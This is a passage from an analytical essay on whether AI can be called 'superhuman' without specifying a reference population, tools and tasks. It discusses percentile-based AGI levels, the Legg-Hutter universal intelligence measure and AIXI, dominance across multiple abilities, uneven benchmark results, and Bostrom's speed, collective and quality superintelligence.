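AI researchers have adopted ranking by percentile almost unchanged. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines levels of progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most of the cognitive tasks people can do. An "Emerging" system is equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system must meet a level's standard on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level. The paper criticizes an earlier definition of AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, for not specifying which tasks or "which people" it meant.

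"Levels of AGI" ranks a system against adults who have the relevant skill, so it would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This choice can change the rating a lot. Suppose one adult in five can write fluent English, and a system writes better than 60% of them. That system would be rated Competent. If the comparison included all adults, the same system would beat 92% of them and be rated Expert.

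In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education as the reference population. They would test people and AI systems on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and report the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms on each. They warn that even a good sample probably won't capture the full range of human ability, and that it is hard to put error bars on the best score in a sample. Any claim that a system beats 100% of humans is therefore hard to support, since the best human is unlikely to have taken the test.

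*A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult" as its standard. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) defines superintelligence partly as outperforming groups of human experts, "or best-in-class automated baselines", on every family of tasks tested. If the baselines are automated, the comparison group includes AI, and each system that meets the standard can become the baseline for the next. A system could therefore stop qualifying as superintelligent because a rival released a better one.

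Reports of AI overtaking experts also depend on who the experts were and what they were allowed to use. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares human and AI scores on several tests. In one, AI diagnosed difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* better than physicians did, but the physicians were generalists working without a search engine. Specialists who could look things up might have beaten the same AI score, so two people could agree on all the results and still disagree about whether AI has overtaken doctors.

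The reference population can consist entirely of machines. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied the methods of intelligence testing to 19 language models, using five AI benchmarks as the test. He looked for a general factor, a single number that accounts for as much of the variation in scores as possible, and rescaled it so that the weakest model got 0 and the strongest got 100. GPT-4 got 58, and o1-preview, from September 2024, got 100. If Krakauer added a much better model, o1-preview's score would fall even though the model itself had not changed.

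Krakauer's results also suggest that how well a single number describes ability depends on the population. In humans, the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in test scores. In his 19 models, it accounted for 90%, which he attributes partly to early models being bad at everything and later ones being good at everything. When he divided the models by period and used four benchmarks, the share was 92% for the eight models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% for the four released from September 2024 on. Four models are too few to establish a trend.

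### People with better tools

After choosing a group of people, we still have to decide what tools they may use. Burnell and colleagues want to test an AI system together with its built-in tools, since users will get the whole system. They admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They recommend at least giving the human participants the same tools as the AI. Morris and colleagues leave the matter open but give an example in which tools clearly belong in the comparison. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, we should compare it with people driving cars that have modern safety technology, because those are what it would replace.

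A machine's IQ can depend heavily on whether the people it is compared with can use tools. Suppose a machine's raw score is 60, and people average 50 when they work alone and 70 when they have a search engine, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. By the earlier arithmetic, the machine has an IQ of 115 compared with people working alone and 85 compared with people who can search. Chess is a real example, since for some years after Deep Blue's victory, a person working with a chess program could still beat a program playing alone.

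In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They use "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They acknowledge that human performance is "a moving target", because better technology, education and textbooks make people more capable. In the extreme case, no machine could ever qualify as ASI, because humans could hypothetically match it on any task by building a superintelligence of their own and giving it the task.

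To avoid this, they fix the comparison group. A superintelligence must at least outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using the technology and culture of 2010. It must also be faster, perhaps ten times or more. For a group of 30,000 experts, that means doing better than 300,000 person-years of work in a year or less. They also considered calling a system superintelligent once a large group of humans working with it could do no better than the system alone. They rejected this partly because it would be harder to meet, possibly much harder if people can greatly extend their abilities with AI.

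Holding the experts' technology fixed at a particular year gives "superintelligence" a more or less definite meaning, much like scoring everyone forever against one year's test norms. But someone still has to choose the year, and a machine that outperforms 30,000 experts with the technology of 2010 might not outperform the same experts with the technology of 2026. Nobody can test this reference group either, because nobody is going to take away a whole research field's modern equipment for ten years. The best substitute is probably the record of what real fields of that size achieved in the decade or so before 2010.

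### Who would notice an explosion

Waiting for an event so dramatic that everyone notices it might not let us avoid all these choices, because people in different positions might notice different things, or nothing. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagined a society of software minds whose computers keep getting faster. He compared what these "insiders" would experience with what "outsiders", ordinary humans watching them, would see.

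If the extra computing power speeds up the minds and their virtual surroundings equally, the insiders can't tell. A conversation that used to take an hour still takes an hour by their clocks. If they can see the physical world, it seems to slow down, and the people in it seem slower but no less clever. Hutter also considered computing speed that rises to infinity by a finite date. The insiders could then live through an endless future before that date, while the outside world would seem to them to slow to a halt.

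Outsiders would at first see the minds think faster, and perhaps better. They could record what happened and study it in slow motion, but they would fall further behind, and eventually their equipment would be too slow to record it. Hutter thought the virtual society might come to look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random. He doubted that outsiders would still connect it with intelligence. He asked whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither the minds nor the outsiders experience one.

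Hutter also considered using the extra computing power to add more minds rather than faster ones. Each individual would stay limited, but the society might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. He did not think the society had to keep becoming more intelligent as it grew.

Speeding up everyone in a world equally is like adding ten points to everyone's raw test score, which leaves every IQ unchanged. People inside it would notice if some of them sped up more than others, or if they began to solve problems they couldn't solve before. Hutter called his scenarios caricatures and expected an actual virtual world to contain minds that differed in both speed and intelligence. Even an equal speedup that nobody inside noticed would still have happened.

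The technology writer Kevin Kelly reached a similar view for different reasons. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay that he reposted twenty years later, he called the singularity a "traveling mirage", partly because an exponential curve seems about to go vertical wherever the chart ends. People drawing the chart in 1800 would also have concluded that the singularity was near. His main reason was that people can't see a change to a new level of organization until they have reached that level. He thought early humans acquired language so gradually that none of them could have announced that they were now talking.

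Kelly has since agreed with a reader that the older idea of a singularity was about a phase change rather than exponential growth, which makes his point about charts less relevant. His point about language is better, but it concerns what people could see at the time, and historians could still conclude later that language began in a particular period.

### The argument as a whole

Nobody seems to have published a full argument that there can be no unique singularity because levels of intelligence are relative. But it is easy to put one together from these parts:

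1. A level such as "superhuman" is a rank within a reference population.
2. There are many possible reference populations, and they change as people gain tools and education.
3. A machine can overtake different populations at different times.
4. So there is no such thing as "the" moment when machines overtake human intelligence, unless someone specifies the population.

Morris et al. and Burnell et al. provide the first step by defining their levels as percentiles of a human sample. Genewein et al. provide the second. None of them argues against a single singularity on this basis. Genewein et al. suggest that AI may bring a series of great changes instead of one, but their reason is that progress may keep accelerating. Hutter and Kelly add that we can't always identify the right moment by asking what people notice.

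Orion's Arm's *Singularity Levels*, part of a science-fiction project, comes closer to the conclusion. It describes a numbered series of singularities, each leading to minds inconceivable to those at the level below. A short blog post, *The event horizon is near*, has a good image for the difference between fixed and moving populations. Someone watching a black hole from a fixed position sees the event horizon in one place, but to someone falling in, it always seems to be further down. Similarly, the people of 2010 might be overtaken on a definite date, while people who keep getting better tools might always expect to be overtaken a little later.

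In a 2017 essay on his blog, The Technium, Kelly argued that there is no ladder of intelligence, because intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking. He noted that no scientific evidence supports ranking animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla in a single order of intelligence. So a claim that machines have overtaken people has to specify the tasks being compared and how much each one counts, as well as the population.

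Each reference population therefore has its own crossing point, and "the" crossing is undefined until someone specifies the population, its date, its tools and the tasks. The usual prediction omits these details, so it is incomplete, but it is still coherent because once someone supplies them, there is a fact about whether and when the crossing happens.

Overtaking several populations also doesn't imply several explosions. Suppose an AI system improves enormously within a year, overtaking the median adult in February, the best individual in every field in April, and the best that 30,000 experts can do together in November. Those three crossings are all part of one explosion. If they took sixty years instead, there might be no explosion at all. To count explosions, we need to know how fast the machines improved and whether they stopped improving between crossings.

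### "Hot" and temperature

The main objection to the argument is that a relative label can be based on an absolute quantity. A day that people in Reykjavik call hot might seem cool to people in Dubai, but its temperature is the same whoever measures it, and water at sea level boils at 100°C whatever anyone considers hot. In the same way, "superhuman" may be relative while the ability it describes is not, and something dramatic may happen when machines have a certain amount of that ability.

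Genewein and colleagues take roughly this position. They treat AGI and ASI as rough marks on a continuum based on the Legg-Hutter measure, a formal score for performance over all computable tasks. They see no need for precise thresholds as long as ASI is well above AGI. Hutter thought that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, even though nobody can say exactly why. He also thought that the difference is not just speed. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar reply, conceding that intelligence is not a simple one-dimensional quantity but maintaining that there are levels AI has not reached.

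The IQ examples also support the objection. Your IQ changed from 115 to 85 between the two populations, but your raw score was 60 in both. The Flynn effect is visible only because people answered more questions correctly than their grandparents had, and publishers had to renorm the tests to keep the average IQ at 100. A raw score measures something besides rank, though it does so poorly because it depends on which questions the publisher included.

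The objection is strongest when applied to the intelligence explosion. Whether improvements in AI set off the chain reaction that Yudkowsky described doesn't depend on how the AI ranks against high-school graduates or teams of experts. So an intelligence explosion could begin at a fairly definite time, even though machines overtake people at many different times.

The analogy with temperature shows only that an absolute quantity might exist. People could tell hot from cold long before they had thermometers, and they needed further work to establish that thermometers all measured one thing. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes to stop anchoring progress to human performance and focus on how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This looks promising because time is an absolute quantity, but the paper still defines its goal as a system that can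 adapt to "exceed humans at any task humans can do", which again depends on which humans are meant and what tools they have.

Much of the argument therefore holds as a criticism of how people talk. A forecast of "superhuman AI by 2030" is too vague to check, since two forecasters could agree about everything that will happen and still disagree about whether the forecast will come true. The argument also weakens one reason for believing in a highest level of intelligence. Any scale that ranks machines by the share of people they beat has to end at 100%. Morris and colleagues put every system that outperforms all humans on their top level, Superhuman, whether it barely beats the best person or is vastly better, much as the Wechsler test gives 160 to everyone at or above its ceiling. They add that a system might do things no human can do at all, such as communicating with animals. Every human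 would score zero on such a task, so any machine with some success would outperform all of them, however poorly it did. Two machines could both be Superhuman even if the gap between them were as large as the gap between the weaker machine and humans.

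## Whether intelligence can be measured without a reference population

Percentiles and IQ scores rank people and machines against one another. The best-known attempt to measure intelligence without a comparison group is *Universal Intelligence*, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007). Legg and Hutter reviewed definitions psychologists had proposed over the previous century, and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this phrase into a formula that gives every possible agent a number.

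The number depends only on what the agent does, so it stays the same when a better system appears, unlike a score on Krakauer's scale for language models.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps both coins after a correct guess. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the money is the reward. Almost any game, puzzle or exam fits this pattern. The intelligence of an agent is then

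Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

where

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far;
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1;
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1;
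- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, called the reference machine;
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit;
- Σ means that we add up the weighted rewards over all the environments, and Υ is the total.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, the expected next number in the IQ test sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. An agent that looks for simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which have most of the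 weight.

Adding up results across many environments also limits the effect of luck. Legg and Hutter imagined someone who offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and hands over each note if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player says yes. If the person offering the notes secretly plans to shoot anyone who accepts the thirteenth, a player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might refuse it and survive, but will do badly in most other games.

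A toy case with two agents and three tasks shows how the sum works. The program lengths are unrealistically short to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Task | Shortest program | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing coins | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Alternating between two buttons | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Chess | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Agent A scores 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.0125 = 0.5625, and agent B scores 0.2 + 0.075 + 0.125 = 0.4. So A is more intelligent, although B plays perfect chess and has a higher plain average of the three rewards (0.57 versus 0.5).

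The actual gap would be far larger. If the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits, then playing it perfectly adds at most about 10<sup>−301</sup> to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter therefore rated Deep Blue below a very simple program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one. They found this reasonable because Deep Blue would have been useless if someone had changed the rules of chess, whereas Garry Kasparov would still have played well.

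Legg and Hutter did not know how a human would score on their measure of intelligence. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialized for handling information from human senses. They wondered whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as people. The measure defines intelligence without reference to people, but its use in forecasts is limited because we would still need the human score to say that a machine is superhuman, and nobody has it.

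### AIXI and the top of the scale

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had devised earlier. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives simpler environments higher probability, using the same weights 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> as the measure. It updates these probabilities after each observation. Before each action, it considers every possible future under every remaining hypothesis and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. It gets the highest score because it maximizes the same weighted sum that the measure uses to score agents.

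Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K. To be sure that a program is the shortest that produces a result, you have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those will still be running when you check, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. You can keep finding shorter programs, but you may never know you have found the shortest. Even if we knew every value of K, working out every possible future would take an impractical amount of computing. Genewein and colleagues therefore treat AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum, which increasingly powerful superintelligences could approach without reaching.

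Many different agents can come close to the highest score, so its existence doesn't mean that there is one supreme intelligence and that everything else is a poor copy of it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that ordinary programs can get as close to AIXI's score as you like. For example, a program could use a table of the actions AIXI would take in its first million steps, then repeat a single action forever. The paper's version of the measure gives later rewards less and less weight, so if the table is long enough, what the program does afterward makes almost no difference to its score. There are infinitely many such programs, and they can behave completely differently once the table runs out. Two copies of the same program would also have identical scores. The proof shows that these programs exist, but not how to fill in their tables.

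The scale has a highest level, AIXI's score, but the theorem implies that no program reaches it. Some programs come arbitrarily close, so for any program we could build, there is another that scores higher.

A tiny difference in score may also correspond to a large difference in ability. Two agents could score the same to three hundred decimal places even if one played perfect chess and the other couldn't play at all. In his 2012 paper, Hutter drew a distinction that also applies to his own measure, between "numerical" intelligence, a score such as IQ, and "real" intelligence, what we would intuitively call intelligence.

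### Which reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a chess program is short. Legg and Hutter answered that you can write a translator between any two machines' languages. Switching machines therefore adds at most the length of the translator to any program, and for reasonable machines the translator should be short.

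But each bit changes a weight by a factor of two, so a ten-bit translator can change weights about a thousandfold. In the toy case, suppose that chess takes one bit on another machine and the coin game takes three. Agent A's score falls to 0.3 and agent B's rises to 0.625, though both agents behave as before.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and still listed objectivity among the measure's virtues. In a 2015 paper, Hutter and Jan Leike called the measure "entirely subjective".

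Leike and Hutter imagined an environment in which an agent's first action is to press one of two buttons. One gives it the maximum reward forever, and the other gives it nothing forever. They chose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on which button it presses first. An AIXI designed for a different machine may press the wrong button, which would place it among the least intelligent agents possible. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any program, including one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can.

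These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to exclude them. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but the calculation had no solution. We could require any acceptable machine to have a short translator to and from a standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard.

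So the measure replaces the choice of a population with the choice of a machine. This is progress, because the chosen machine stays the same while people's tools keep improving, but not everyone would have to accept the resulting scale. Some critics also reject the reasoning behind the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls Legg and Hutter's attempt conscientious but does not accept Occam's razor as a reason for defining intelligence this way.

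### Tasks that people care about

Even with a good reference machine, a score over all computable tasks might be a poor measure of ability at the tasks we want done. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that you would not want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about roads, whereas Google's self-driving system already knows a good deal about them. Google's system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but those don't matter to its passengers.

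Genewein and colleagues reply that this is the wrong comparison because AIXI is a method of learning. They say it should be compared with the method used to train a language model, or else be given the same training data as the model. They accept that a specialized method might beat AIXI on any particular set of benchmarks, but say AIXI is guaranteed to win eventually as the set gets broader.

They also suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could limit the measure to tasks of "current and future human interest". A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal, so they mention a softer version that gives more weight to tasks that interest people. I think either version would make the score more useful, but both would make it depend on people again. People would serve as judges of which tasks matter, and could disagree about them, rather than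 as competitors for the machine to beat.

### Intelligence with many dimensions

Some critics think that no choice of weights could be right. Kevin Kelly objected to a ladder of intelligence and, in the same 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Kelly thought that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. He noted that machines as a group can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but two hundred years after the industrial revolution, no single machine yet beats an average person at every physical task. He expected the growth of AI to resemble the Cambrian explosion, in which many new kinds of animal appeared,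 rather than a nuclear explosion.

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue the case more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They accept a definition of intelligence much like Legg and Hutter's, the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but deny that there is any non-arbitrary way to divide up and weight all the possible goals and environments. One model might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, and an equally plausible model would give a very different number. They add that people also succeed only in a narrow range of environments, and that almost all our plans would fail at the bottom of the sea, for example.

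They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI's intelligence "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They don't take a bizarre mistake as proof that a system is unintelligent, since people fall for optical illusions that might look ridiculous to a mind that saw through them. Following the philosopher Susan Schneider, they expect AI to become extraordinarily capable without ever passing through a roughly human stage, and they doubt that it will come to outperform us at virtually everything.

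Their argument counts against the idea of an intelligence explosion as well as a top level. They point out that a chart of exponentially growing intelligence needs intelligence on its vertical axis, and if there is no such quantity, it can't grow exponentially. This is a good objection to the chart, but it doesn't rule out explosive growth in a narrower ability that people can measure directly, such as skill at AI research.

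### When the weights stop mattering

Suppose system A scores 9 on writing and 3 on planning, while system B scores 5 on writing and 6 on planning. With equal weights, A leads by 12 to 11. If planning counts double, B leads by 17 to 15. The two tie when planning counts one and a third times as much as writing. If no weighting is better than the others, there is no fact about which system is more intelligent overall.

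Now add system C, which scores 10 on writing and 7 on planning. C leads B by 5 points on writing and 1 point on planning, so any positive weights give C the higher total. C beats A in the same way. If C had scored only 5 on planning, B would win if planning had enough weight. So one system beats another under all positive weights exactly when it is at least as good at everything and better at something. Mathematicians say that the first system "dominates" the second, and they call a ranking like this a partial order because it leaves some pairs, such as A and B, unranked.

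Dominance also doesn't depend on the units. Squaring all the writing scores would change the size of C's lead, but C would still lead. A claim of dominance therefore avoids a problem with measuring growth, which can look explosive on one scale and modest on another.

The computer scientist Ed Felten used this idea to answer Kevin Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Playing center field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major league center fielder is vastly better at it than Felten because they are far better at every one of those skills. In the same way, a machine could be more intelligent than a person even if intelligence has many dimensions. Felten thought Kelly could be right about all the other points in his essay and superintelligence could still exist.

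This seems to me to fully answer the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but it doesn't show that any machine will be smarter in this sense. A reader commenting on Felten's post said that we know fairly well what skills a center fielder needs, and asked whether we understand intelligence that well. A machine could dominate us on the list of abilities and still be worse at something we forgot to include.

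The longer the list of abilities, the harder it is for one system to dominate another. If two systems were equally matched on 21 unrelated abilities, the chance that one would beat the other on all 21 is about one in a million. Real abilities tend to improve together, so the actual chance is higher, but ties and reversals are still common. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests AI models on 21 visual abilities. GPT-6-Astra came first outright in 11 and tied for first in 3. Qwen-3.8-Max came first outright in 5 and Seed-Evolving in 2, so no model dominated the rest.

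Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other over all computable tasks, even one that does nothing. Hutter's 2002 proof that no agent dominates AIXI therefore doesn't set AIXI apart. For any two agents that would act differently in some situation, there is a computable environment that leads them into that situation, rewards one of them forever for its choice, and gives the other nothing. So if superintelligence means beating people at everything, "everything" has to mean some limited set of tasks. Little is lost by this limit, because hardly anyone would care about environments designed to reward doing nothing.

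### Whether a machine needs to win at everything

Yudkowsky and Soares also grant that intelligence is not one-dimensional. They note on If Anyone Builds It that humans reached the moon despite many mental limitations, and that chimpanzees are far less capable than we are. They think a similar gap could open between AI and humans.

Their comparison doesn't require one side to be better at everything. People are no better than squirrels at remembering where acorns are buried, but squirrels have gained little from this. To win a contest, one side has to be better at the things that decide it, such as planning, invention and cooperation. An AI that could outdo all of humanity at science, persuasion and strategy would be just as consequential if it remained poor at reading neon signs. Kevin Kelly may be right that such a machine would be different from us rather than above us, but that would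 do little to help anyone competing with it. But the fact that one species pulled far ahead of another doesn't show how likely machines are to pull far ahead of us.

Felten instead concluded that if machines remain better at some things and people at others for a long time, machines will overtake us gradually, in one dimension after another, with no single moment of transition. By the strict standard of dominance, the date of superintelligence depends on the last ability in which people still lead. That ability may be a minor one, and the most important changes could come years earlier.

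### How uneven AI is now

Recent tests confirm that AI's abilities are uneven. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Oran Kelly, Anastasios Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), is a Google benchmark of 544 questions that most people can answer. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in front are not steaming. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The researchers wrote new questions, each aimed at a single skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and reviewers agreed that it was simple and relatable and that failing it would be shocking. The final set has 136 families, each with one of these questions and three close variants.

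Of the 18 models tested, the five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and in every family they could get a right answer within four attempts. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged only 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best result, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it could do reliably ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

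Part of this drop is arithmetic. Anyone who is right 97% of the time and errs at random will get four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. People make careless mistakes too, so a fair comparison would test them just as many times. The researchers also chose questions that models had already failed, so the results don't measure how often AI fails at easy tasks in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than it did with text and symbols. Meanwhile, as Oran Kelly and colleagues mention, AI has contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

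Vision provides an almost exact real-world example of systems A and B. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine local details into a whole image. On one family of tasks, the best model scored 88% and people averaged 71%. On another, the best model scored 18% and people averaged 89%. Only seven people took part, but the small sample is unlikely to explain a 71-point difference.

The weak spots vary from model to model, though. In *HumanVQA* (2026), 518 questions about images were each answered correctly by at least 85% of participants. The eleven strongest models all got 261 of these right, and on all but two of the rest, at least three of the models were correct. A system that combined several models might therefore have fewer gaps than any one of them, if it could identify which model to trust.

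Gaps between human and AI performance can also close. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, was designed to be easier for people than for AI. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The site's owners used to state that this was better than every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have since crossed that sentence out. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that AI is strange at present, but it is less clear whether it will stay strange in ways that matter, since developers can see the embarrassing failures and work on them.

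### Putting models on one scale

A single scale can be useful even when abilities are uneven. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models take all the same tests, and each test is informative for only a limited time, because early models all score close to zero on a hard benchmark and later ones all score close to 100% on an easy one. But if some models have taken both an easy test and a harder one, their results can link models that have no test in common. Researchers call this "benchmark stitching".

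The method assumes that

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)).

Here C<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability and D<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α<sub>b</sub> controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once.

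The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed both by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, a commonsense test called WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%. Gaps between models can be compared on this scale, so the gap between two models can be half as big as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But it is meaningless to say that GPT-5 is 66% more capable than GPT-4, because a different zero would give a different percentage, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

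A fit based on a single number accounts for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The variation it misses follows a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves locating images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite on both. Greg Burnham, analyzing nearly the same data, found that two numbers could capture most of the variation. One is roughly general capability, and the other, which he named "Claudiness", reflects being strong at programming but weak at vision and mathematics.

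The scale's weights also depend on which benchmarks people happened to build. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, although the questions would be the same. They suspect that their collection leans toward mathematics and reasoning, and many benchmarks are unrealistic. The scale doesn't account for speed or price. Because all 179 entries are AI models, it can show whether one model is ahead of another, but not whether either is ahead of humans.

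## Whether there are further levels above human intelligence

A scale like the one Ho and colleagues built has no top, so a better model can always get a higher score. But the score doesn't show how the model is better. A machine that scores far above people might differ from them only in degree, doing what they do with more speed, memory and copies of itself, or it might differ in kind, having thoughts that people could not follow however long they had.

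There is at least one level above human intelligence if machines can differ from us in kind, as a physicist seems to differ from a chimpanzee. Extra time would not help a chimpanzee understand quantum theory, just as thinking faster would not help the dog in Vinge's example reach a human insight. A calculator differs from a person with a pencil only in degree, because it multiplies two eight-digit numbers almost instantly and the person can get the same answer in a few minutes. If machines can differ from us only in this way, any line between "human" and "superhuman" is one people draw for convenience.

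### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom divided superintelligence into three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the third chapter of his book, summarizes:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster, like Vinge's "weak superhumanity".
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. It improves when it gains members or organizes them better, and it is best at tasks that split into parts.
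- A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice. It need not be faster or better at the things people can do.

Speed and numbers are both differences of degree, but they don't help equally. Someone who works at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once may be only a little faster than one. Groups also spend effort communicating. The guide suggests that a single fast mind could do anything a comparable group could, at least as well.

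One commenter on the guide doubted that adding members to a group helps much, even in science. Using four lists of significant advances, the commenter calculated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about the same factor. The commenter blamed poor organization, while a graphene researcher blamed the shortage of easy discoveries, which Thorstad also describes. If either explanation is right, a million copies of a good researcher would achieve much less than a million times as much as one.

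Quality is the form of superintelligence that might differ from human intelligence in kind, but Bostrom's definition doesn't require this, since a task that would take people ten thousand years is also one they can't do in practice. Bostrom also thought that each form could eventually lead to the others, so all three have the same "indirect reach". For example, a very fast mind could spend what felt like centuries designing a mind of higher quality. But building a mind that understands something is different from understanding it yourself. If the two were the same, people would already be equal to every machine they will ever build. Genewein and colleagues avoided crediting people with the abilities of machines they might later build by limiting their human experts to the technology of 2010.

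A strict test for a level above human intelligence has to separate finding an answer, checking it, and understanding why it is right. A machine differs from people in kind only if it finds answers that people could not understand even with unlimited time to study them.

### How much room there is for more of the same

The case for large differences of degree is strong. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares compare transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, the fastest of which fire about a hundred times a second. Even if a machine needed a thousand transistor steps in a row to do the work of one neural spike, an assumption generous to the brain, it could think 10<sup>9</sup> / (10<sup>2</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup>) = 10,000 times faster than a person, completing a century of thought in less than four days.

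This estimate of what the hardware allows assumes that somebody already knows how to write the program. Even then, not all of the machine's work would go 10,000 times faster, because an experiment on living cells takes as long as the cells take to grow. Genewein and colleagues list such delays among the limits on any superintelligence, along with the speed of light, imprecise measurements and problems that no computer can solve.

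They also list six advantages of digital minds that grow as computers improve. They don't sort these by Bostrom's forms, but most are easy to match to one.

| Advantage | What it allows | Form it adds to |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Speed |
| Processing speed | Longer or broader reasoning in the same time | Speed |
| Working memory | Keeping far more in mind at once | Perhaps quality |
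| Independence from particular hardware | Moving to a better computer, possibly while running | Speed |
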